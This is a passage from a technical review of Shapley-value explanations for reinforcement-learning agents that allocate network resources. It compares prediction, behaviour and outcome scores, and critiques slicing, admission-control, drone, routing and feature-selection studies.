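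The prediction scores work differently. An observer who doesn't know which junction the vehicle has reached predicts 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. The sign at the first junction lowers that estimate because it shows the vehicle is still far away. Direction gets the same score as distance because a right-pointing arrow appears only at that junction on this trip.

The equal split comes from conditional filling-in, as it did for queue and delay. If the vehicle follows only the arrow and turns at random without it, direction gets the whole behaviour score of 0.5 and the whole outcome score of 5 at the second junction.

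The prediction scores, −0.25 and 0.25, average to zero over the two junctions, as do the behaviour scores for turning right. Beechey and colleagues proved that, with conditional filling-in, both kinds of score always average to zero over the states the agent visits. Outcome scores need not average to zero, and here they average 1.25 per feature.

### How prediction scores can mislead

Some software users treat an attribution of the value estimate as an explanation of the agent's choice. Beechey and colleagues give examples in which this credits features that don't affect the choice, and others in which it misses features that do.

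In one small grid, the best action is always to move north, and the features are the agent's x and y coordinates. Moving north is worth 8 in the two squares farther from the goal and 9 in the two nearer ones. With neither coordinate known, the estimate is the average, 8.5. In a far square, learning y lowers the estimate to 8, whether or not x is already known, so y has a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would move north whether or not it knew either coordinate, so the outcome scores are correctly zero in every square.

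In the Tic-Tac-Toe example, the agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and every state has an expected return of zero. In the state examined, the opponent is about to complete a line and the agent has to block it. All nine squares still have a prediction score of zero, because no square changes the forecast of a draw. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, since an agent that missed them might fail to block and lose.

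The sign of a prediction score can also be misleading. Beechey and colleagues study a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the agent guesses a two-letter code. After the first guess, a clue shows that one letter is in the right place. The clue has positive behaviour and outcome scores because it helps the agent choose its next guess and increases its return. But its prediction score is negative, because two codes remain possible and a different clue would have left only one.

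Prediction scores sometimes match the agent's choices. In a game where the agent can re-roll either of two dice to reach a total of 10 or more, Beechey and colleagues found that a die has a negative prediction score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. With a 3 and a 6, for instance, the scores are −0.22 and 0.23. But the agent in this game can replace each feature directly, whereas an xApp cannot directly replace a long queue with a short one.

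### One decision in the radio cell

In the running example, the three calculations give different scores for the same decision. Suppose the other features are fixed, the queue is long in half of the recorded states, and the agent raises the low-latency share exactly when the queue is long. Suppose also that its Q-values are accurate. When the queue is long, they are −4 for "raise" and −6 for "hold", as before. When the queue is short, suppose they are −2 for "raise" and −1 for "hold".

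Since only the queue varies, its score is the output in the current state minus the average output:

| Output | Long queue | Short queue | Average | Score of the long queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of raising | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Q-value of "raise" | −4 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Q-value of "hold" | −6 | −1 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
| "Raise" minus "hold" | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Predicted return under the policy | −4 | −1 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

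The outcome score needs a separate calculation. An agent without access to the queue length would raise half the time and obtain an average return of −5 in this state. The actual agent obtains −4, so the queue length's outcome score is +1, assuming that this exact state does not recur.

The agent raised because the long queue lowers the expected return of both actions, but that of "hold" more. An engineer who saw only the score of −1 for the chosen action's Q-value might wrongly conclude that the long queue counted against raising.

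This example also shows that value-function scores can help explain behaviour when an agent chooses by comparing Q-values, as a DQN does. Beechey and colleagues write that such scores have no relation to an agent's performance or behaviour, which is right for a critic that takes no part in the decision. For a DQN, because Shapley values are linear, subtracting one action's scores from another's explains the gap between their Q-values. In the table, −1 − (−2.5) = +1.5. This difference explains the size of the agent's preference but not the choice itself, because a feature can widen the gap between two actions without changing which one has the higher value.

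Suppose the same policy runs in a lightly loaded cell, where the high-throughput users need 20 blocks and the low-latency users need at most 8, even when their queue is longer than usual. Everyone gets enough whether the agent holds or raises. The queue length still determines the action and has a behaviour score of 0.5, but its outcome score is zero, as at the first road junction. Its prediction score could be negative if long queues tend to precede busy periods, when users will lose out whatever the agent does now.

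An operator who read the behaviour score as a measure of how much a feature matters to customers might spend money on a better queue measurement for a quiet cell, where it would make no difference to customers.

### What outcome scores can add

With more than two actions, behaviour scores can also misrank features by their effect on performance. Beechey and colleagues describe a grid position in which the x coordinate raises the probability of the best action more than the y coordinate does, but the two contribute equally to the return because x also raises the probability of the worst action. The same could happen in Delavari and Farooq's agent, which has 49 actions. A demand reading might raise the probability of both the best change in the reserve and a very bad one, and a score for the best action alone would not show the second effect.

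A feature can have a negative outcome score even when the policy is good. In a taxi simulation where the agent must collect a passenger and then drive to a destination, Beechey and colleagues found that before the pick-up, observing the destination lowers the return. This happens because the Shapley formula includes cases where the agent observes the destination but not the passenger's location, which makes it more likely to drive straight to the destination. Removing the destination from the agent's inputs would still be a mistake, since the agent needs it once the passenger is aboard. Likewise, a negative outcome score for packet delay would not be a reason to remove the delay measurement.

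These outcome scores are local, meaning they measure the effect of withholding a feature in one state only. For an agent that acts ten times a second, one less informed decision may hardly affect the return, even if the feature matters greatly over an hour. Beechey and colleagues therefore also define a global version, which withholds the feature in every state and averages the effect. In another small grid, the global scores are 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. An operator could use global scores to decide which measurement feeds to make more reliable.

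*BXRL* (2026), a framework for explaining specific behaviours of an agent, notes that a feature can strongly affect how the environment changes and still get an outcome score of zero if it doesn't help the agent choose an action. For example, the load on a neighbouring cell might lengthen queues for minutes without changing the best action. *BXRL* also proposes replacing the return with another measure of what the agent does. This would suit slicing agents, whose return combines several services. An operator could ask how much the agent's use of the queue reading reduces late packets, and separately how much it worsens service for video users.

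### What networking papers explain

Papers on network agents apply attribution to different outputs. Khan and colleagues, whose agents allocate spectrum to vehicles, explain the Q-value of the chosen action. The preceding arithmetic applies to their attribution scores, so the scores alone do not show why the agent preferred that action to the others.

*FAROS* (2026), which describes a slicing agent that uses forecasts, explains the actor's output instead. Over 1,500 explanations, the mean absolute SHAP value is highest for a measure of temporal risk (0.187), followed by predicted future service quality (0.146), the downlink coding scheme, which governs how much data each radio block carries (0.098), and the number of blocks granted (0.076). These scores describe the agent's behaviour, so they are closer to what an engineer means by "which inputs drove this action". But a predicted quantity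 is computed from other measurements, and its score does not show which of them mattered.

The actor's output may also differ from the command that reaches the base station. *FAROS* therefore reports a separate audit of final commands, which found 263 interventions in 4,500 rows, or about 6 percent. It presents its SHAP results as descriptive attributions of the actor only. If an intervention overrides the actor, the actor's scores explain a proposal that the network did not carry out. The same problem arises in Delavari and Farooq's agent whenever its filter removes the action with the highest Q-value.

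Eldeeb, Chergui and Debbah (2026), in *XAI-Guided Conservative Decentralized Execution for Offline Multi-Agent Network Slicing*, explain a joint value estimate. Their method, X-CODE, trains three agents in simulation, one per slice, to share the processor of an edge server (a computer close to the base station). Each agent chooses one of seven amounts of computing power. If the three requests exceed the server's capacity, the simulator records a conflict and applies a default allocation. Each agent observes four features:

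- its slice's traffic load;
- its CPU gap, the difference between its default allocation and what it last received;
- the queue of data waiting for computation;
- the queue of data waiting for transmission.

During training, the joint value is the sum of three terms, one per agent. In operation, each agent uses only its own term and chooses the amount of computing power that maximizes it.

Eldeeb and colleagues apply SHAP to the joint value. The CPU gaps of two agents contribute most to it, followed by those agents' traffic loads. For the remaining agent, traffic matters most. The scores of the queue features cluster around zero. Eldeeb and colleagues use these results to interpret the agents' learned allocation behaviour, and also use attributions to adjust the training rewards.

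The scores do not fully support the interpretation. A large score for the CPU gap means that the estimated value of the joint action depends strongly on the last allocation. This does not show that the gap determines the next allocation, because a feature that raises the values of all seven options equally has no effect on the choice. Conversely, Eldeeb and colleagues describe the queues as usually making small corrections to the estimate, but a small correction can decide between two options with nearly equal values. It would therefore be wrong to tell an operator that these agents ignore queues. Comparing each agent's seven values with and without the queue readings would show whether the queues affect its choices.

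The training data are 10,000 steps recorded under random allocations, so a score computed on one of these steps may concern an allocation that the trained agent would never choose.

*Prioritized Value-Decomposition Network for Explainable AI-Enabled Network Slicing* (2025) also starts from a joint value but divides it among slices rather than measurements. This can show which slice accounts for most of the estimated value, but not which measurement led to an allocation.

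The table sets out what each kind of score would allow an operator to say about a long queue in the running example.

| Output explained | What the operator can say | What needs another calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the action | The queue length made the agent more likely to raise | Whether raising helped users |
| Q-value of the chosen action | With this queue, the agent expects less from raising than it usually does | Why it preferred raising to holding |
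| Joint value estimate | With this queue, the estimate for all slices together is lower | Why any one agent chose its allocation |
| Return obtained | Using the queue length in this state improved the expected return | Which service gained and which lost |

Some older work treats the number of the chosen action as the output to explain. Beechey and colleagues object to this for discrete actions, because filling in unknown features means averaging the output. If action 3 adds blocks to one slice and action 7 removes them from another, their average, 5, is the label of an unrelated action. Explaining action probabilities avoids this problem because an average of probabilities is still a probability.

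Researchers have also applied SVERL to admission control, in which an agent decides which requests a network accepts.

### Approximating the scores with FastSVERL

Computing exact SVERL scores is feasible only for small problems. FastSVERL, by Beechey and Şimşek, estimates them with two networks, one for hidden features and one for the scores. A final correction spreads any shortfall equally over the features so that the sum of the scores satisfies the Shapley efficiency property.

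Outcome scores need an extra network. Each combination of a state and a subset of features defines a slightly different policy with its own expected return. Even a version of Mastermind with 53 states and 8 features has 13,568 combinations. FastSVERL handles them all with one network, which takes the current state, the state to explain and the subset as inputs and outputs the expected return. To collect training data, the program repeatedly picks a state and a subset. The agent acts on only the chosen features when it is in that state, and acts normally otherwise. The program can also reuse the original agent's stored experience. Doing so sped up learning in the Mastermind test, but it works only if the stored experience covers the relevant states.

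In this small game, where exact values are available, the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. This still allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which would matter for a score of 0.25. Errors also accumulated, since each network was less accurate when it learned from another network's estimates instead of exact values.

Beechey and Şimşek then tried versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states. Training the Shapley network for behaviour took between 0.7 and 0.8 million updates in each, so larger games did not need more training. But they could not compute exact Shapley values for these versions, so the tests show only that training converged. As they point out, a low training loss means that the network reproduces the estimates it learned from, which may be wrong.

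The outcome scores are the least certain. The final training loss for these scores rose from 0.16 to 0.63 and then 0.76 as the game grew, though part of the rise may reflect the larger returns possible in longer games. Beechey and Şimşek have no proof that the network estimating these returns converges to the right values.

Operators will often have only logs from earlier versions of an agent. FastSVERL can give more weight to logged actions that the current policy is likely to take. In Mastermind, this reduced the error, but fresh data from the current policy worked better. In a small grid, weighting made the estimates worse unless the weights were rescaled to add up to 1 in each batch.

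SVERL's definitions assume a fixed policy. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanations alongside a learning agent to test whether they would stay accurate as its policy changed. With one or two explanation updates for each policy update, the error rose sharply while the agent was improving fastest, but it stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. With several learning agents, the other agents' policies would have to stay fixed too.

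The theory also assumes that the agent observes a state containing everything relevant to the future, and it defines the expected return from that state. In Mastermind the code is hidden, but the board shows every guess and clue, so the agent has all the available evidence. An xApp has only a partial view, and it can receive the same list of numbers under light or heavy interference from a neighbouring cell. Beechey and Şimşek write that their methods also apply to partially observable settings, but an outcome score would then be an average over the hidden conditions and might not fit the conditions at the moment an operator is investigating.

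Continuous measurements are also a problem. Instead of using a neural network to handle hidden features, FastSVERL can look up a recorded state that matches the known ones. This halved total training time for behaviour scores in the small Mastermind game and was as accurate as using exact values. But the lookup depends on finding exact matches, and two queue lengths measured in bytes are rarely the same. Beechey and Şimşek call continuous states a key challenge because stored experience covers them only sparsely. They tested the method on games and grids, not on an agent that allocates network resources.

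## What have attributions shown about agents that allocate network resources?

In *Verifying Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Network Slice Admission Control*, Asdikian, Amro and colleagues (2025) applied SVERL to a simulated agent that accepts or rejects requests for new slices. They wanted to know why it rejected requests that the network had room for. An operator would ask the same before deploying such an agent, since each of these rejections looks like lost business.

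### An agent that rejects requests it could serve

The simulated network has 15 nodes, each with 50 to 80 units of processing capacity (CPU), joined by links with 30 to 50 units of bandwidth. Requests for network slices arrive one at a time, 50 per episode. Each requires 5 to 20 CPU units on each of three nodes and 5 to 10 bandwidth units on each link between them. An accepted slice stays until the episode ends, so free capacity never increases during an episode.

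The agent is an A2C actor-critic with a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries information from earlier requests to later ones. For each request, it receives 14 numbers, most about the network and two about the size of the request. Asdikian and colleagues trained it for 300 episodes with a discount factor of 0.85.

They checked each decision with an integer linear program, an exact optimisation method. The program searches for a way to place the requested nodes and links without exceeding any capacity, which establishes whether the network could have served the request at that moment. The reward combines this result with the agent's decision:

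| Agent's decision | Could the network serve the request? | Reward | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit | Yes | Revenue divided by cost, between 0 and 1 | 42% |
| Admit | No | −0.4 | 0% |
| Reject | Yes | 0 | 29% |
| Reject | No | 0.4 | 29% |

Half of the agent's rejections therefore concerned requests that would have fitted. Asdikian and colleagues call them proactive rejections.

However, the figure of 29 percent overstates how many more requests the agent could have served, because the program checked each request separately. If sizes are spread evenly over the stated ranges, the whole network has about 975 CPU units and an average request uses 37.5, so only about 26 average requests can fit into an episode, even if bandwidth never runs short. The agent admitted 21 of 50 requests. If those were of average size, it could have served about five more, not all of the 14 or 15 that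 it turned away.

### What the ranking contains

Asdikian and colleagues computed scores for the proactive rejections only, then averaged the absolute values. The features came out in this order:

| Place | Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Standard deviation and average of node degree | Number of links at each node |
| 3 | Links embedded | Links that accepted slices use |
| 4, 5 | Free and occupied bandwidth | Capacity of the links |
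| 6, 7 | Free and occupied CPU | Capacity of the nodes |
| 8 | Nodes embedded | Nodes that accepted slices use |
| 9 | Number of nodes | Size of the network |
| 10 | Average path length | Distance between nodes |
| 11 | Number of links | Size of the network |
| 12 | Bandwidth requested | Size of the request |
| 13 | Standard deviation of path length | Variation in distance |
| 14 | CPU requested | Size of the request |

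Low free capacity and high occupied capacity mostly pushed the agent towards rejection. Asdikian and colleagues conclude that the agent responds mainly to network conditions, such as congestion, and only slightly to the request itself.

The top two features may be further measures of congestion, although Asdikian and colleagues treat them as a separate finding about topology: the agent is more likely to reject requests when nodes have few connections. For these features, they cite an earlier paper by one of their co-authors, Troia (2022), *Admission Control and Virtual Network Embedding in 5G Networks*. That paper counts only nodes with free CPU and links with free bandwidth, and computes the average degree over those nodes at each moment. The physical wiring presumably stays the same from one request to the next, so if Asdikian and colleagues used the same definitions, a fall in average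 degree probably means that links or nodes have filled up.

Other features overlap even more directly. Free and occupied bandwidth add up to the total, so in a network with fixed capacity, either can be calculated from the other. The same is true of CPU. The counts of embedded nodes and links both rise as the agent accepts slices.

SVERL's conditional filling-in splits credit among such overlapping features. Suppose congestion raises the probability of rejection by 0.4 and a large request raises it by 0.15. If four features measure congestion equally well, each scores 0.1, so request size ranks first even though congestion has the larger effect. In this study the network features ranked highest despite sharing credit, which supports the broad conclusion about congestion. The order among them is much less informative. An operator could not infer from it that bandwidth is a tighter bottleneck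 than CPU, because the available amounts of both fall together as slices accumulate.

### Why request size came last

Asdikian and colleagues suggest that request size scored low because the requests were similar. All were low-latency requests, and the largest bandwidth demand per link was only twice the smallest. CPU demand varied more, from 15 to 60 units for a whole request, so similarity is a weaker explanation for why CPU demand ranked last.

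The choice of cases probably also lowered the score for request size. When the network is nearly full, large requests no longer fit, so their rejections count as correct and drop out of the analysis. The remaining requests, which the agent rejected proactively, are likely to be smaller and more alike than the full set it received. Including admitted requests could move size up the ranking.

Asdikian and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether the size of a request affects the agent's decision. Such a test would raise the requested CPU from 5 to 20 units per node while keeping the network's state and the LSTM's memory fixed. If the probability of rejection did not change, the agent's decision would not depend on size in that state, which an operator who sells both large and small slices would need to know. The memory would have to be fixed because it can lead to different decisions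 for two requests with identical feature values, and the 14 scores have no entry for it.

The most useful number for an operator, the share of needless rejections, came from the integer program. The attribution scores also show that the agent grew more cautious as the network filled, but this was already visible in its decisions. Asdikian and colleagues note that it admitted slices readily at first and then became more selective. The reward may explain much of this caution, since the agent receives 0.4 for a correct rejection and no penalty for a needless one.

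### Which output was explained?

Asdikian and colleagues define their score as a contribution to the probability of an action. A probability can change by at most 1, so neither a score nor an average of scores can exceed 1 in absolute value. The axis of their ranking plot, however, runs to 6.

They also extracted value predictions from the critic, but these do not fit the scores well either. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.85, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7. Given the shares in the table of outcomes, the average reward per request is at most 0.42 + 0.29 × 0.4, or about 0.54, which limits the average return to about 3.6. A mean score near 6 would require a single feature to typically shift the estimate by almost the largest possible return. Low free capacity also has mostly positive scores, which for a return estimate would mean that the critic predicts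 more reward when the network is full.

The scores could instead explain the actor's raw outputs, which have no upper limit and which the network converts into probabilities. Or the scale could have changed when Asdikian and colleagues converted their results into a format that the SHAP software can plot. They do not state the unit. The unit can affect the ranking of features as well as the scale, because a feature can raise a raw output a great deal while barely changing a probability of rejection that is already close to 1.

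Meer, Hörmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management*, trained a DQN to choose which base station a drone connects to as it flies. Their account of the output being explained is similarly ambiguous. They describe it as the choice of station in one place and as the "logit" of each action in another, although a DQN outputs Q-values and a logit is the raw score from which a probability is computed.

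In these results, a long queue of unsent data raises the output. That would be odd if the output were a Q-value, because the reward falls as the queue grows, so a long queue should normally lower the expected return of every action. It would make sense if the output measured a preference for changing stations, since a drone with a full buffer gains more from a stronger link. The plot summarising many decisions does not show which action the output refers to, so an engineer cannot tell whether a long queue makes this drone more likely to switch or to stay.

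### Do rankings carry over to other conditions?

Several of the researchers who studied admission control also explained an agent for optical networks, where operators divide each fibre's spectrum into slots. In *Beyond Performance*, Mehyeddine, Natalino and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train the agent to send each request along one of the three shortest paths or reject it. The agent observes 18 features: the bit rate, the two end points, and five figures for each path, such as the number of free slots. It receives a reward of 1 for each request served and 0 otherwise. The researchers again asked why the agent rejected requests that would have fitted, and they explained its probability of rejection.

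The feature ranking differed between the two test networks. The average size of the free spectrum blocks on the shortest path ranked first on the NSF topology but 14th on a German network. The top feature on the German network, the size of the first free block on the second-shortest path, ranked 11th on the NSF network. Mehyeddine and colleagues call their conclusions topology-dependent, but traffic could also have changed the ranking, because it was uneven on the NSF network and uniform on the German one.

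Mehyeddine and colleagues also interpret similar patterns in different ways. On the NSF network, plenty of free spectrum on the third path sometimes pushed the agent towards rejection, which they describe as a form of strategic reservation for later demand. On the German network, high average free space on the paths also contributed to rejection, but they suspect a flaw in the agent's reasoning. The attribution scores cannot distinguish a strategy from a flaw. A simulation could do so by forcing the agent to accept these requests and counting how many later ones it has to block. If blocking rises, the rejections were worthwhile. They do not report this experiment.

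All scores on the German network were positive or zero. Mehyeddine and colleagues infer that the agent tends to reject without relying on specific signs in its inputs. But by the nullity axiom, every score would be zero if the agent ignored all its inputs.

The pattern may come partly from the calculation, which uses a table of recorded states and their action probabilities. If the software fills in hidden features only from states that match the known values exactly, the value of a feature that varies widely, such as average free space, may match just one recorded state. That value is then enough to determine the action probabilities, so the feature gets credit even if the policy never uses it. If every single feature identified the state, all 18 would get equal shares of the credit. These shares would be positive whenever the agent was more likely than average to reject, as it usually would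 be in a set of rejections.

The drone study found a more stable ranking. Meer and colleagues computed scores on simulated states and on measurements from about 90 real flights. The length of the data queue ranked first and the drone's position second in both. The measures of signal strength and quality swapped ranks, and low values of one of them tended to push the output up in the flight data. The trained network was the same in both cases, so such shifts come from the states it received. They can help an engineer notice differences between the simulator's radio conditions and real ones. However, the agent did not control those flights, so the agreement on the top two features does not show that its decisions would have worked well in the air.

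### Rankings that echo the reward

Queue length's top ranking would not have surprised the drone agent's designers. They included it in the state because a drone with an empty buffer can postpone changing station. The first term of the reward also favours a short queue. The agent changed station a median of 12 times, compared with 75 for a conventional scheme and 32 for a more advanced one. Meer and colleagues credit the combination of queue length and signal measurements for the reduction. But the DQN agent differs from the other two schemes in more than its use of queue length, so to test this explanation they would have to train the agent without that input and count the changes again.

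A study of routing shows an even closer connection between ranking and reward. In *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence for RL-based Networking Solutions*, Murcia, Caicedo and colleagues (2025) explain an agent that learns routes through a simulated 23-node, 37-link version of the European research network GÉANT. The agent stores its Q-values in a table instead of a neural network. Its state is only the switch the traffic has reached, so it does not observe the condition of the links. Link measurements affect learning through the reward, a weighted sum of terms for available bandwidth, delay and packet loss in which a lower total is better.

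Murcia and colleagues obtained scores by training a second model, a set of decision trees, to predict the Q-values from the link measurements. This model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the Q-values. Bandwidth scored highest, followed by delay and then packet loss.

The original reward gave all three terms equal weight, so this ranking does not show that the designers favoured bandwidth. Bandwidth may have come first because it varied most across the recorded links. The ranking also cannot show which state features the agent used, because the link measurements were not among them.

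Murcia and colleagues then tried different reward weights, guided by the scores, and kept the two versions that performed best. One has weights of 0.6 for bandwidth, 0.3 for delay and 0.1 for loss. The other has weights of 0.65 for bandwidth and 0.35 for delay, and leaves out loss. They compared both with the original agent under 16 traffic patterns from different times of day.

In the busiest hours, average link delay fell by up to 19 percent with the first version and 13 percent with the second. In quiet periods, the original agent's delays were up to about 19 percent lower. Murcia and colleagues explain that the new versions may take a longer route to find more bandwidth, which helps only when links are congested. The single ranking, drawn from all traffic conditions together, did not show that the benefit depended on traffic.

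Packet loss fell by 9 percent overall in the version whose reward ignored it. When the network is busy, full links cause both delay and loss, so avoiding those links reduces both. A low score for packet loss therefore did not mean that loss was unimportant to users or that the agent could not reduce it.

This experiment tested new reward weights, not whether the scores described the original agent correctly. The search over weights might have found the same settings without SHAP, and Murcia and colleagues do not report a comparison with an unguided search.

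### Unexpected features and direct tests

An attribution is most informative when it reveals something the designers did not expect. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra, 2025) reports such a case in a simulation with three phones and three base stations. The scores are built into the agent's actor network. For each decision, the network computes a weight for each of its 13 inputs, multiplies each input by its weight, and adds the results and a constant to get the output for an action. Each input's contribution is therefore part of the calculation and needs no approximation. The agent performed slightly worse than an ordinary PPO agent.

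In one decision, a phone's existing connection to station 3 counted in favour of connecting to station 1, which Nowosadko and colleagues had not expected. They hypothesise that the agent learned that phones connected to one station are often connected to the other, because the stations are close together. Even exact contributions cannot confirm this explanation. The weights depend on the inputs, so removing the connection to station 3 could change all the other contributions too. Running the agent again with that input switched off would show whether it affected the choice.

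Xiao and colleagues describe a general version of this check, which masks the features that an explanation highlights, or adds noise to them, and tests whether the output or the performance changes accordingly. Khan and colleagues instead mask the lowest-ranked features of their vehicle agents and measure network performance. *Cold-RL* (2025) reports only removal tests, for an agent that decides which files a web server should delete from its cache. The share of requests served from the cache fell by 31 percent without file size as an input, by 18 percent without the time between requests, and by 12 percent without the expiry time. These numbers measure how much the agent's performance depends on each input, which a ranking of mean absolute scores does not.

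Without a test of this kind, a ranking shows which inputs the explained output varied with across the recorded states. That can be enough to detect an agent that depends on a measurement it should ignore, or to choose which inputs to test first. It does not show that changing one of those inputs would change the decision, because the inputs tend to change together in those states.

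## Can importance scores be used to simplify or train the agent?

Engineers can also use importance scores to change an agent. Some remove the lowest-ranked inputs and train a smaller agent on the rest. Others use the scores during training, for example by adding a reward bonus when the agent's scores have a desired pattern. An agent can get smaller or better even if the scores were wrong, although researchers often treat these gains as a sign that the scores were right.

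### Removing the lowest-ranked inputs

Khan and colleagues trained vehicle agents that each choose a frequency band and transmit power for one pair of vehicles exchanging safety messages. Other vehicles use the same bands to reach the base station, so a bad choice causes interference. For each band, an agent observes how well its own pair's signal travels, how strongly every other transmitter interferes, and the total interference from everyone's last decisions. With K pairs and N bands, there are (K + 2) × N state features, or 24 for four pairs on four bands and 80 for eight pairs on eight bands.

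Khan and colleagues start from the Deep SHAP ranking described earlier, which is an average over all agents, and remove features as follows:

1. Run the trained agents on stored test states and record the average reward.
2. Mask the lowest-ranked feature and measure the average reward again.
3. If the average has changed by less than a threshold, mask the next feature as well and repeat.
4. When the change reaches the threshold, stop and discard every masked feature except the last.
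5. Train new, smaller agents on the remaining features.

Masking features cumulatively is a sensible precaution because it can detect harm that appears only when two features carrying the same information are both masked.

| | Four vehicle pairs | Eight vehicle pairs |
|---|---|---|
| State features per agent | 24 → 19 | 80 → 58 |
| Network weights per agent | 34,544 → 22,424 (about 35% fewer) | 347,920 → 185,912 (about 46% fewer) |
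| Average training time | About 26% less | About 11% less |

With four pairs, the smaller agents reached about 97 percent of the original agents' reward in training, and in tests their total data rate was less than 7 percent lower on average. With eight pairs, Khan and colleagues report that the smaller agents reached about 97 percent of the original total data rate and that most links were faster. They attribute the faster links to the removal of uninformative inputs. When a looser threshold removed about 38 percent of the features in the four-pair network, performance fell.

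Most of the saving in weights comes from a design rule that ties the width of the hidden layers to the number of inputs. Khan and colleagues make the three hidden layers 5x + 8, 3x and 2x neurons wide, where x is the number of inputs, so removing inputs also narrows every hidden layer. If they had removed the 22 inputs but kept the hidden layers the same width, each agent would have lost 22 × 408 = 8,976 weights, a few percent of the total. Without a comparison to a network that has narrower hidden layers and all 80 inputs, it is unclear how much of the saving required feature selection, or whether the narrower network accounts for the faster links.

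The study also does not compare SHAP with other ways of choosing features. Its baselines are the original agents, a single central agent, a rule that always transmits at full power, and random allocation. None of them removes 22 features at random or drops one of each highly correlated pair. The inputs overlap by design, because the total interference on a band is the sum of the individual interfering signals, each weighted by its last transmit power. Many different sets of 58 features might therefore work equally well. Khan and colleagues argue that simple statistical filters ignore how the agent uses its inputs, and that retraining the agent on many subsets takes too much computation. These are reasonable arguments for using SHAP, but they do not show whether its ranking beats a random one.

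Three details of the procedure could also lead an engineer to remove the wrong feature:

- **The masking value.** The algorithm replaces a masked feature with its variance, which measures spread and need not be a typical value. If packet delay averaged 5 milliseconds with a variance of 1, a masked agent would receive a delay of 1, as if the network were almost idle.
- **The averaging.** All agents drop the same positions in their input lists, because the ranking is an average over agents. An agent with a stricter reliability limit may need an input that the others do not.
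- **The performance measure.** The reward deducts only the amount by which a link's error probability exceeds its limit. A link with an error probability of 0.001 and a limit of 0.0001 makes errors ten times too often, yet loses just 0.0009 of reward. Masking an input that matters mainly for reliability might barely change the average.

Khan and colleagues therefore check reliability separately by measuring how often the worst link stays within its error limit. With four pairs and a limit of 0.0001, it did so about 98 percent of the time with the smaller agents and 98.3 percent with the originals. They report that the gap between methods widens at stricter limits, which matter most for safety messages.

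Using the average reward on stored states is reasonable for these agents, because channel conditions mostly do not depend on the agents' earlier actions. It would be riskier for a slicing agent. Masking the queue length might reduce the reward only slightly in any single step but let a backlog build up over the next hundred steps, so an engineer would need to run whole episodes.

### Removing distance from an energy-harvesting agent

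In *Explainable AI-based Feature Selection Method for Energy Harvesting-assisted IoT Network*, Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison with a method they call XAI-LyDRL. They simulate ten small devices that harvest energy from a radio beacon. In each time slot, the agent decides which devices process their own data and which send it to a nearby server by reflecting the beacon's signal. For each device, it observes five features: the channel gains from the beacon and to the server's access point, the distances to both, and a running count of the device's energy deficit, called a queue.

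Tang and colleagues computed one set of Shapley values for the agent's probability of sending the data and another for the objective it optimises. They then expressed each feature's mean absolute score as a share of the total:

| Feature | Share for the policy | Share for the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Two channel gains together | 90.8% | 98.1% |
| Energy queue | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Each distance | Below 0.5% | Below 0.5% |

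Tang and colleagues removed both distances, which reduced the inputs from 50 to 30, and trained a new agent with the same hidden layers. The new agent processed 5.039 megabits per second, against 5.061 for the original, a difference of 0.4 percent. Removing the inputs also reduced the number of weights by 23 percent, from 5,674 to 4,394. They give only one figure for each agent and don't report the variation between training runs, so the small difference could be due to chance.

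They conclude that the agent had learned how distance determines channel quality. A simpler explanation is that it never needed distance. In their equations, the harvested energy and the data rate depend on the channel gains and not directly on the distances, so an agent that receives the gains can ignore distance without having learned how the two are related. An engineer could have removed the distances from the agent's inputs after reading the equations, although real networks are rarely described so completely.

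A feature's rank can depend on the conditions under which the agent was trained. Tang and colleagues trained separate agents for different levels of transmit power and computing speed. The energy queue's share of importance was between 10 and 40 percent when either was scarce, but almost zero when both were plentiful. An engineer who ranked features only under plentiful conditions might have removed the queue too, leaving the agent without it when energy ran short. The queue's share also depended on which output was explained, and was more than four times as large for the policy as for the objective.

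### The original agent and its replacement

If an agent retrained without a feature performs well, the remaining inputs contain enough information for the task. The original agent may still have depended on that feature.

Suppose the original agent in the running example based its decisions entirely on packet delay and ignored queue length, although the two rise and fall together. An engineer removes delay from the inputs and trains a new agent, which learns to use queue length instead and performs just as well. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that the original agent did not need delay, because a faulty delay reading in the live network would still disrupt that agent's decisions.

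The same example shows that a feature with a high score may not be necessary. The delay would have ranked first for the original agent, but the new agent works without it. One agent's ranking is therefore only a rough guide to which features another agent needs, especially when features are correlated.

Masking features without retraining tests the original agent, provided the masked values are realistic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a guarantee for shuffled data that also applies to the existing network. It does not cover Khan and colleagues' ranking, because they used Deep SHAP on unshuffled states. Khan and colleagues' masking step checks the ranking more directly, but it covers only the lowest-ranked features. Masking the top features too would show whether they matter more than the ones the procedure removed.

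These doubts may not matter much to an operator who wants a smaller agent, because testing the new agent is enough, whether the idea for it came from SHAP, an engineer's judgement or a random draw. They matter when someone cites the smaller agent as evidence that the explanation of the larger one was correct.

### Turning SHAP values into a reward

Feature removal uses importance scores after training, but Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy (2023) used them during training in *Explanation-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy 6G RAN Slicing*, which they describe as the first study of its kind for 6G networks. Their simulated base station has 100 blocks and three slices, with one agent per slice. Each agent observes its users' average signal quality, its slice's traffic and the capacity left by the other agents, then takes a multiple of 10 blocks. The ordinary reward depends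 on how closely the allocated capacity matches demand.

To this they add a bonus for decisions whose SHAP values are concentrated on few features. For each of 32 decisions drawn from the agent's memory, softmax turns the absolute SHAP values φ into shares p, and the entropy H measures how evenly the shares are spread:

pᵢ = e^|φᵢ| / Σⱼ e^|φⱼ|

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

bonus = 1 / (largest H among the 32 decisions)

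total reward = ordinary reward + μ × bonus from the previous step

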